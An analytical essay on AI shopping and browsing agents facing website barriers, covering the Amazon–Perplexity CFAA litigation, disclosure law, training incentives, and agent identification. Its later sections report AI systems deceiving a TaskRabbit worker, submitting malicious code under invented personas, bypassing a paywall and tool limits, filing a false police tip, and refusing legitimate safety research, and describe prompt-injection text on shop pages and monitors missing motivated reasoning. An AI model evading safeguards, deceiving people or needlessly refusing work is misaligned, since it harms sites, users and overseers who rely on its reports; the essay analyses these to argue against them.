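Neither the proxy principle nor Cloudflare's principle settles how often an agent may check a site. A single agent is not especially fast. In Xu and Li's test, the median agent visit lasted slightly longer than the median human one. But agents don't get tired or bored, and Rijo quotes Cloudflare's observation that sites plan their capacity around human limits. Suppose a user tells her agent to look for returned concert tickets every minute. It makes 1,440 checks a day, where she might have made ten. The proxy principle can be read as allowing this, because she was free to check that often, or as forbidding it, because she never would have. Cloudflare's principle makes the operator answerable for the extra load but doesn't set a limit. The ticket seller has to set one, and a check every ten minutes would be enough for an eager buyer.

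Many agents together can crowd people out, even if each one behaves politely. If 2,000 users want a Saturday table at the same restaurant and each user's agent checks every ten minutes, the booking site receives 288,000 checks a day. A person checking by hand is unlikely to find a cancelled table first. The proxy principle applies to each agent separately, and by that standard none of them is doing anything wrong. Under Cloudflare's principle, the restaurant could keep a rule of one booking per customer if it could tell customers apart, but agents would still find the cancelled tables first. A waiting list would solve more of the problem than either principle, because it removes the advantage of constant checking.

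Cloudflare also argues that blocking intermediaries and asking users to switch them off will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. That may prove right, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites data showing that user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold in 2025. But if agents are still only about 0.2% of visitors, as Packer counted, most sites can block them today and lose few customers.

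The proxy principle is hardest to apply to advertising. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent should have the same economic obligations as its user. But people reading a free article have no obligation to look at the ads, and many block them, so an agent reading for them would owe the publisher nothing. Bandara and colleagues therefore add a rate-limited free tier, and subscriptions that charge by the amount of text an agent reads. These may be good ideas, but they don't follow from treating agents the same as their users.

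Cloudflare's principle accounts for the publisher's loss. *terms.txt* cites a study in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. The study concerned search summaries and reconstructed which summaries people had seen, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. But an agent that reads the article for its user gives that user even less reason to visit the site.

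A site can count almost anything as part of its "business relationship" with users. If a newspaper may block agents because they don't see its ads, Amazon could argue that it is entitled to show shoppers its sponsored products. But the newspaper has a better case for charging or blocking agents, because it would earn nothing from their visits, while Amazon would still earn money from their orders.

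## What does the law let websites forbid?

An online shop can ban AI agents in its terms of service, but a court might not enforce the ban against the company that made the agent. US websites have often used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, to try to keep out unwanted software. Amazon's suit against Perplexity was the first CFAA case about an AI agent to reach a federal appeals court, which ruled for Perplexity in August 2026.

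### Two terms that Congress left undefined

The CFAA makes it illegal to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and obtain information that way. The same wording applies in criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits. A company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

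Congress defined neither "access" nor "without authorization". At the start of 1986 the internet linked only about 2,000 networks, as EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) points out, and few people ever used someone else's computer. Now everyone who opens a web page does. Courts have since narrowed the law's reach, mostly by arguing about authorization:

- ***Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016).** Power Ventures ran a site that combined a person's social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook.
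- ***Van Buren v. United States* (Supreme Court, 2021).** A police sergeant looked up a licence plate in exchange for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose, so the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down for a given person. It left open whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract can too.
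- ***hiQ v. LinkedIn* (Ninth Circuit, 2022).** hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In a preliminary ruling, the court concluded that "without authorization" doesn't fit public pages, because they have no gate.

Under *hiQ*, a shoe shop can't easily use the CFAA to stop an agent from reading its public product pages. A customer's account is different because it requires a password. If she gives an agent access to her account, these cases don't settle whether the shop may still refuse it. *Power Ventures* suggests that the shop may. The agent's operator could cite *Van Buren* in response, arguing that the customer's password still works and the shop objects only to her choice of software.

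### Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon says the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents and that Perplexity later resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

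The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon was able to block it only briefly. Amazon then sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

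On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She followed *Power Ventures* and found that users' permission was not enough once Amazon had revoked its own. She barred the Assistant from Amazon's site and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the order on March 17, before it took effect.

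### Why the route of the data mattered

On August 4, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, a question that the court in *Power Ventures* had skipped. The answer depended on how Comet works:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
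3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The Assistant performs the action in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon from her computer.

Perplexity's servers exchange data only with the user's machine, and the user's password never leaves that machine. The judges therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. They treated the Assistant as a tool because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and that word covers people and companies but not software.

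The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They were concerned that, under Amazon's reading, users could be prosecuted for conspiracy, or for aiding and abetting, because they had asked for the purchase (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*).

| Software | What contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
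|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures' service | The company's own systems | Liable after Facebook withdrew permission |
| BrandTotal's browser extension, which passively collected data from Facebook pages | The user's browser | No liability for the extension |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser | Liability unlikely (preliminary ruling) |
| A hosted agent such as Muse | The operator's servers | Undecided |

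The route of the data can't be the only test of who accessed a site, though. A criminal can use malware on a stranger's laptop to break into a bank without his own computer ever contacting the bank, yet nobody would say the laptop's owner accessed the bank. Comet differs because the user asked it to visit the site.

Amazon disputed that second point when it asked for a new hearing. It argued that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then decides to enter Amazon, presents the user's stored login and clicks through the account. Amazon said the user in that case never chose to visit its store. This is a fair objection to calling every visit the user's own act, but it doesn't apply when the user names Amazon. Even a user who asks only for paper towels has signed in to Amazon and switched on the Assistant.

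The ruling seems more vulnerable on the California statute. That law defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes unauthorized access (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). A company whose servers choose each click has arguably caused the access, even if another machine sends the request. The judges still held that the two claims "rise and fall together", because it was the user who gained access.

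### Would a hosted agent fare differently?

Perplexity won largely because its servers did not contact Amazon's, but a hosted agent contacts the site from its operator's servers. The judges explicitly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

If a court found that the operator had accessed the site, it would then have to decide whether the operator was authorized. *Power Ventures*, which the August ruling did not overturn, would be relevant again. Amazon has told Meta that Muse's visits violate its policies, much as Facebook warned Power by letter. Meta therefore seems to be at greater legal risk than Perplexity when its agent enters a customer's Amazon account. *hiQ* would still help Meta on public product pages.

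Wu would base liability on whose task the agent was performing rather than on where the browser was running. Courts would presume that an agent performing its user's task has the user's right to enter the site. The site could rebut the presumption by showing that the agent's operator had used the visit for its own purposes, such as building a price database. The site can't see the user's instruction, but Wu argues that it can examine the agent's requests and obtain more evidence through the lawsuit.

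Eric Goldman, a law professor, draws a comparison to the *Cablevision* copyright case in his comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In that case, a company ran video recorders for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. By that logic, the user of a hosted agent would be the one who accessed the shop.

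Wu's test makes more sense than one based on location, because buying the same shoes through the same account has the same effect on the shop wherever the browser runs. A location test also creates a bad incentive. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. Operators that follow this advice will build local agents, which are the hardest for sites to detect.

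### The dispute over who controls the web

Amazon argues that the ruling weakens site owners' power to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive agents that enter secure systems. A shop does need a way to stop dangerous software, even when its customers chose it in good faith. But Amazon had little evidence of such danger. According to Cooley, the judges found its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Amazon also claimed that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price for the user, but the judges considered that claim weak and abstract.

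Perplexity accuses Amazon of trying to stifle competition so it can promote its own AI tools and show shoppers more ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's position is awkward because its own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites.

Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity because they feared Amazon's theory would be used against other software. EFF, a digital-rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla and others, arguing that if a site could make it hacking to use software its owner disliked, it could forbid password managers, screen readers and price-comparison tools.

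ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, focuses on journalists and researchers. Many of them study online platforms with automated tools, sometimes through volunteers who share what they see in their own accounts. If a cease-and-desist letter could withdraw authorization, a platform under investigation could threaten its investigators with criminal liability. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit from X. This is good evidence that legal threats deter research, though the researchers were not reacting to the CFAA alone.

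Both briefs also argue that most of Amazon's pages are public, so *hiQ* should protect anyone who reads them, even while logged in. This argument works for comparing prices but not for the checkout or the user's past orders, which Amazon keeps behind a login. The August ruling didn't resolve this because the judges addressed only "access", not authorization.

### What the ruling left undecided

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under two statutes, given the evidence so far. They said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and were not ruling on tort claims. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Other federal appeals courts are free to disagree. Rijo's summary that Amazon cannot use these statutes against agents on a shopper's own machine is therefore too strong, although lower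 courts in the western states will probably reach that result for agents built like Comet.

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity on September 10 and left the August ruling in place. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

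### Contract, trespass and anti-circumvention law

Pearl Cohen, another law firm, expects contract law to become the main area of dispute. Although hiQ succeeded in the appeals court, for example, the district court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Contract law works best against someone who has agreed to the terms. A shop whose terms forbid agents can close the account of a customer who uses one. Suing her would make little sense, since the shop made money on her $112 order and would struggle to show any loss. Amazon could close Comet users' accounts, but it would lose customers by doing so, and Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed any.

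If the operator never accepted the shop's terms, the shop could instead claim tortious interference, which means that the operator knowingly induced customers to break their contracts and so harmed the shop. The shop would again have to prove the harm. Goldman warns that sites could write so many restrictions that ordinary people break them without knowing. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon did.

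Trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property, also applies to servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California stopped a crawler that was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court limited the tort to cases where the visitor damages the computer system or impairs its operation. One agent looking at thirty pairs of shoes does neither. An operator whose agents together overload a booking site is a more plausible defendant, especially if the agents run on the operator's servers and the site can trace the load there.

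The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a federal court found that software for getting past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably violated it. A site can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a financial loss. If a court counted every solved CAPTCHA separately, the agent's operator would owe at least $200,000 for 1,000 of them. The site would first have to show that the CAPTCHA protects copyrighted material, such as its product photos, and doesn't just limit traffic. It is also doubtful that an agent circumvents anything when it enters a valid password with the user's consent.

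The federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids getting around the measures a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits. If a seller allows four tickets per customer and an agent switches accounts to buy twenty, those behind the agent could be violating the act, regardless of who "accessed" the site.

### Must an agent disclose that it is one?

Amazon complained that Comet didn't disclose when it was shopping for a person. The Ninth Circuit didn't require disclosure, but it didn't approve of concealing the agent either. No general US law seems to require an agent to identify itself to a website. The closest laws protect people from being misled, so they don't fit cases where a server receives the order.

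California's bot law, as it took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An agent that fills in a shop's order form isn't misleading a person in this way. The law might apply to an agent that poses as human while haggling with someone over used shoes, but only if its user meant to deceive the seller about what the messages said. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or almost all automated, so an account that the user often operates herself probably wouldn't count.

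Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026, is broader because it doesn't depend on an intention to deceive. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That could cover an agent that chats with a shop's employee about a refund, but it doesn't seem to cover one that only clicks through the shop's pages, because no one at the shop interacts with it.

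European payment law requires some companies to identify themselves to the sites they access. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a bank must let licensed companies access a customer's online payment account if the customer consents. The companies must identify themselves each time they connect, using digital certificates specified by EU technical rules. The bank may refuse them only for objective reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent access. The directive therefore requires both identification, which Amazon demanded, and the user's consent, which Perplexity wanted to be enough. It covers only payment accounts and regulated companies, so it gives a shopping agent no right to access a store's website, and an agent's operator would need a licence to rely on the directive at a bank.

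## What should an agent do when a website tries to stop it?

The law leaves much of this question open, so the companies that build agents mostly answer it through training. An agent can fail through evasion, by hiding what it is or working around a restriction meant to stop it. It can also fail through over-deference, by abandoning a legitimate task because of a signal that did not forbid it.

Suppose the shoe shop makes visitors answer a cookie banner before they can continue. An overly deferential agent reports that it can't buy the shoes because the site requires consent. Now suppose the shop blocks all traffic from the agent's operator. An evasive agent comes back through another network, poses as an ordinary Chrome user and places the order. Companies can also build concealment into a product, as Perplexity did when it declined to let Amazon recognise Comet's Assistant.

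Users tend to notice when an agent defers too readily to a block, because a shoe order that never goes through prompts a complaint. If the agent evades the block instead, the shoes arrive, and the user and the shop may never learn how. An operator that listens mainly to its customers will therefore correct over-deference sooner than evasion.

### Why training pushes both ways

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a completed purchase scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an agent that stops at a CAPTCHA and tells the user gets the same score as one that crashes. Any workaround that sometimes succeeds scores higher on average, and a grader that checks only the order confirmation can't detect the workaround.

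The developer can give the agent some credit for stopping. Suppose a completed task scores 1, stopping scores *s*, and a workaround completes the task with probability *q*. The grader notices the workaround with probability *d* and then deducts *P*. The workaround still has a higher expected score than stopping if *q* − *dP* > *s*. If the workaround succeeds 60% of the time, the grader notices it 10% of the time, and stopping scores 0.3, then making stopping the better choice takes a deduction of more than 3, or three times the score for a completed task.

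Giving an agent credit for stopping creates the opposite problem. If stopping always earns 0.3 and completing a task earns 1, the agent does better by abandoning any honest task it expects to complete less than 30% of the time. Blanket refusal training goes further and rewards the model for stopping at anything that resembles a restriction. The model can then learn to rely on crude cues, stopping whenever a page contains a word such as "consent" or "automated".

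Better training would use pairs of similar tasks with different right answers, which developers would have to decide first. For example, an agent asked to buy one pair of shoes should continue if the website's notice prohibits automated price collection, but stop if it prohibits automated purchases.

### Evasion on record

In the best-known early case, described in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 System Card, the model needed to pass a CAPTCHA during a test and asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. A researcher helped the model, so the episode doesn't show an agent working alone, but it involved both parts of evasion, getting around a CAPTCHA and lying about why.

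A far more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, out of its 35 runs.

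In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence on a hard task. A faulty prompt sometimes made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but some runs went wrong even though the agent had the instructions it needed.

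Mythos 5's rate of nine in 43, or 21%, is a poor guide to how often a shopping agent would misbehave, because the testers had asked for hacking. The follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is more useful because it looked at how the model justified its actions. It restarted the task from the model's own summary of its earlier work and simulated everything that followed. To that summary it added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

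With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every sample even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. For three of those five, the gap between answers and actions was no longer clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

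Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's thinking as motivated reasoning. They list 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such tools too. The experiments also show that a developer can't find out how an agent will behave at a barrier just by asking it.

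In September, Anthropic said the misbehaviour in some earlier hacking tests was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A month later, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases from more ordinary work. Claude had exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data protected by a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

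Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) reports that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project, obtained vote totals for which the state of Georgia charges a fee. Claude got them through an old version of the state's website that gave visitors access without payment. This fault in the site didn't waive the fee, which was still a condition of getting the data.

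The false police tip was a different kind of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police site, falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and police never received it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

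No barrier blocked Haiku, so this was not evasion. The case shows that an agent also needs to recognise harmful actions that no one has thought to forbid. Anthropic classes most of the other cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

These cases can't show how often agents evade restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of the earlier Mythos Preview model, reports that Anthropic's monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of single responses. If an errand takes 40 responses, that rate still allows up to 4,000 cases per million errands. The monitors may also miss some cases. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its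 actions look justified.

### Over-deference is harder to find in the data

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how often web agents stop when they should continue. Researchers have tested chatbots for needless refusals since at least 2023, when XSTest used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A comparable test for agents would put harmless banners and notices on working websites and count how often agents abandon their tasks.

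The closest evidence comes from agents doing other kinds of work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in the research at all. This shows that agents can be too cautious about legitimate work, but it doesn't show whether they are too cautious on websites, for example by stopping at cookie banners.

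In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) spent two days testing how Claude's coding tool reads web pages and found that most of the time the tool had not read the page. It refused Reddit, the BBC and The Economist before sending any request because Anthropic had put them on a blocklist. CNN's server rejected a request that identified itself as Claude but answered an ordinary one. The model had no choice in these failures, though a user could mistake them for over-deference. A study of needless stops would therefore have to separate the model's decisions from those of its operator and the site.

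Even a low rate of needless stops would matter on long tasks. If an agent wrongly gives up on 1% of the pages it opens, it completes a thirty-page errand only 74% of the time (0.99^30).

### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. Text from web pages and tools has no authority by default, so the model should treat an instruction on a page as information. The model should also stay within an agreed scope, which covers the side effects it may cause and when it must ask.

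Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, treats instructions in search results and documents in much the same way, but gives more specific advice about obstacles. When Claude meets a denied permission or a confirmation step, it should avoid reasoning toward whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, and be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply. Reporting that it can't do the task is much better than subverting the safeguard. The constitution also treats excessive caution as harmful. Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test was close to what the advice on obstacles warns against, so publishing a good rule is evidently not enough to make a model follow it.

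Both documents leave CAPTCHAs and logins largely to rules for particular products. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it said the agent would ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. That July, users of its successor, ChatGPT Agent, published screenshots of the agent ticking a "verify you are human" box itself and commenting that this was necessary to prove it wasn't a bot. Anthropic advises developers to have a person confirm anything that needs consent, such as cookies, payments and terms of service. That makes sense for payments, but a user who has to approve every cookie banner will soon approve everything without reading it.

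Neither company's document specifies how much weight an agent should give a site owner's wishes when they conflict with a user's instruction. Even if the agent treats a page's text only as information, it still has to decide what to do once it knows the owner doesn't want it there.

### When page text looks like an order

A shop can set conditions for using its own site, and an agent should take them into account, but the shop can't give the agent new tasks. If a product page includes an instruction for AI visitors to email the buyer's order history to the seller, the agent should treat it as a prompt injection and ignore it, even if the shop itself wrote it. The agent would also be wrong to end its whole search because of an instruction on one shop's page to stop shopping, since the shop can set conditions only for its own site.

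The agent must also consider who could have written the text. A customer review may appear on the same screen as the shop's own notices, but its author has no authority over the site. A rival seller could post a review saying that AI agents may not buy a certain pair of shoes, and agents that believed it would recommend the rival's pair instead. The agent can check whether the same rule appears in the shop's terms or its server's response.

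An agent should be more suspicious of permission it finds in page text than of a prohibition, because wrongly believing the permission can do more harm. A false prohibition may keep the user from buying something, but an agent that believes a comment saying the site lets agents skip its login may break into someone's account.

### Six common signals

An agent can proceed, ask the user to decide, hand her the browser for a step, or stop and report. The right response depends on who set the signal, what it protects, and whether the user is entitled to decide.

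| Signal | Who usually set it | What it protects | What the user may authorize | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner | The site, often because of privacy law | The user's privacy | Any choice on offer | Refuse optional cookies and proceed |
| robots.txt exclusion | The site or its CDN | Server capacity and content | A visit on her behalf, but no exception to the site's rule | Proceed with a single errand unless the rule covers it |
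| CAPTCHA | The site or its CDN | The site, against automated abuse | Nothing that makes the agent human | Hand over |
| Rate-limit response | The site's server | Capacity for other visitors | A longer wait or a smaller task | Wait, then proceed |
| Login wall | The site | Accounts, private data or paid content | Use of her own account | Hand over for the login, or ask if she has no account |
| "No AI agents" notice | The site, if the notice is genuine | The site's business, its security or its other users | A purchase she completes herself | Stop and report |

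The cookie banner is the easiest case because it exists for the user's benefit. She can tell the agent her preference once, and if she hasn't, the agent should choose the option that shares the least data. If the site offers only tracking or a paid subscription, the agent should ask her, since she would give up either privacy or money. The choice matters more with a local agent because the cookies stay in the browser she uses every day.

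With robots.txt, the agent has to work out what the rule was for. The shoe shop's sample file earlier barred every program from `/checkout/`. The owner probably wanted to keep crawlers out of customers' carts, so an agent that refused to buy a $112 pair because of that line would be deferring too much. If the file specifically bars the agent, or visits its operator makes at users' request, the agent should stop and report. It should also follow the general rules when it does a crawler's work, such as checking forty shops every hour. An operator that promises stricter compliance, as Anthropic does, has to keep that promise.

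A CAPTCHA is meant to let only humans through, so the agent should not solve it, even though the best models can now solve most of the familiar kinds. The user can solve it herself and let the agent continue, provided the site doesn't forbid agents. This is imperfect because the site may assume that the person who passed the test is still in control, but she has at least seen the challenge and chosen to go on. An agent that hires someone else to solve it, as GPT-4 did, bypasses both the user and the site. If the user is blind and the site offers no puzzle she can solve, the agent should look for another official route, such as a phone number, and report the problem to her.

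A rate limit restricts how quickly an agent can request pages, and the agent can obey it without giving up on the task. If the shop allows one page every four minutes, reading thirty product pages takes about two hours. The agent could narrow the search to the six best matches and finish in 24 minutes, or ask the user whether she would rather wait. Switching to another network to get more pages would be evasion. The operator should also vary its agents' waiting times slightly, so that those that hit the limit together don't all return at once.

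At a login wall, the user's permission matters a great deal because the account is hers. If she has signed in and asked the agent to return a pair of shoes, it can proceed. It should not guess a password, use someone else's account, or open an account under a false name. If she has no account, the agent should ask before creating one, since this means accepting terms and giving the shop her details. If the wall protects paid content, she can authorize payment but can't waive the fee. In the Georgia case, Claude should have reported the fee and asked whether the project would pay it.

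Whether a notice forbids an agent's task depends on its wording. "No scraping" doesn't forbid placing an order, and "no unauthorized bots" may not make clear whether a customer's assistant counts. If the meaning is unclear, the agent should ask the user and mention any risk to her account. If a genuine notice clearly forbids the agent from doing what she asked, the agent should stop, explain why and give her a link to the page so she can buy the shoes herself. Her permission doesn't override the notice, because the shop decides who may use its site.

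### May an agent decide that a barrier is unfair?

That last rule can protect a powerful company from competition. Amazon blocks Muse while its own "Buy for Me" feature shops at other retailers. If every agent obeys every notice, a dominant shop can decide which assistants its customers may use, and it may exclude those that would find the shoes cheaper elsewhere. Some barriers are unintentional, such as the checks that stopped agents at Walmart after it had agreed to admit Muse. An agent that obeys every notice may also follow some that a court wouldn't enforce. People who rely on an agent because they struggle to use the page themselves lose the most.

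But to act on these reasons, the agent would have to decide for itself that a restriction doesn't count. Mythos 5 repeatedly decided this on bad evidence, and its errors all favoured finishing the task. If a model with ten million users misjudges a barrier, it can repeat the mistake wherever the same notice appears, whereas a person would make it once. The site's operators can't see the agent's reasons for evading a restriction, and will probably respond with stricter checks on everyone.

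A habit of evading unfair restrictions might also spread to legitimate ones. Anthropic's October cases involved both other organisations' restrictions and limits in Claude's own tools, which is consistent with a general habit but doesn't prove one. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, provides stronger evidence, because a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research. Most of this spread disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. So a developer might be able to openly permit a specific step, such as ticking a checkbox on sites that have agreed to it, without teaching the model to ignore restrictions in general.

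The case against evasion seems stronger the more other people must rely on an agent whose reasoning they can't see, and nearly every website is in that position. This doesn't justify over-deference, because an agent can read a notice narrowly without judging whether it is fair. When Amazon's rule clearly applies, the agent can tell the user that Amazon doesn't allow it on the site and list other shops that sell the same shoes. She may lose a good price, but she learns what Amazon's policy costs her and can shop elsewhere or complain to a regulator, which she couldn't do if the agent had secretly bypassed the block.

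## What does identifying agents gain, and what does it cost?

When an agent causes harm, the site needs to find someone who can stop it and someone to hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to tracing a car through its number plate. The plate leads to a registry that connects the car to a person, without telling passers-by who the driver is.

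### From a harmful request to a responsible party

Suppose someone uses a hosted agent to try stolen gift-card codes at the shoe shop. To identify that person, the shop must trace the request to the operator, then to the particular running copy of the agent, the user's account and finally a legal identity, and no single scheme covers all of these steps.

| Scheme | Link it supplies | Where the trail stops |
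|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | From a request to the web address that published the key | The address need not name a company, and many users share it |
| OAuth token | From a request to an account and an application at one site | It doesn't connect the agent's actions at different sites |
| Agent ID | From several actions to one running copy of an agent | It leads to a person only if someone has recorded who that is |
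| Identity binding (checking a legal identity and tying it to an agent) | From an agent to a person or company | Whoever holds the record must be willing or obliged to open it |
| Signed mandate | From an order to what the user allowed | It doesn't explain why the agent placed the order |
| Anonymous token | From abuse to one credential that the site can cut off | It hides the person by design |

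An agent ID also helps when an agent hands parts of a job to other agents, because it could link those agents to the one that created them. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token can't make this link, and that a harmful task can look innocent once an agent has split it up.

With a signature alone, the shop can send the operator the time and address of each suspicious request, and the operator has to work out from its own logs which user was responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold users' identities and release them when needed, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. It is still unclear who would do this for agents.

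### Stopping the agent, warning others and keeping records

Sites that want to stop an abusive bot today usually block its IP address. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) notes that this also blocks everyone else who uses the address, sometimes indefinitely, and that people blocked by mistake have little recourse. If agents sign their requests, a site can block one operator with one rule and lift the block once the operator has fixed the problem.

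Chan and colleagues go further and propose a separate entrance for agents. If malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, the shop could close that entrance and stay open to human customers.

Warning other sites is harder. Meunier and Major define no way for one site to share its assessment of an agent with another, and Nottingham quotes a ban in the working group's charter on "[t]racking or assigning reputation to particular bots". Sites could still exchange warnings by other means, and an operator's address is a more durable identifier than an IP address, but it covers all of the operator's users. To warn a second shop about the gift-card thief alone, the first shop would need an ID that looks the same at both. The two shops could then also use such IDs to match honest customers' visits.

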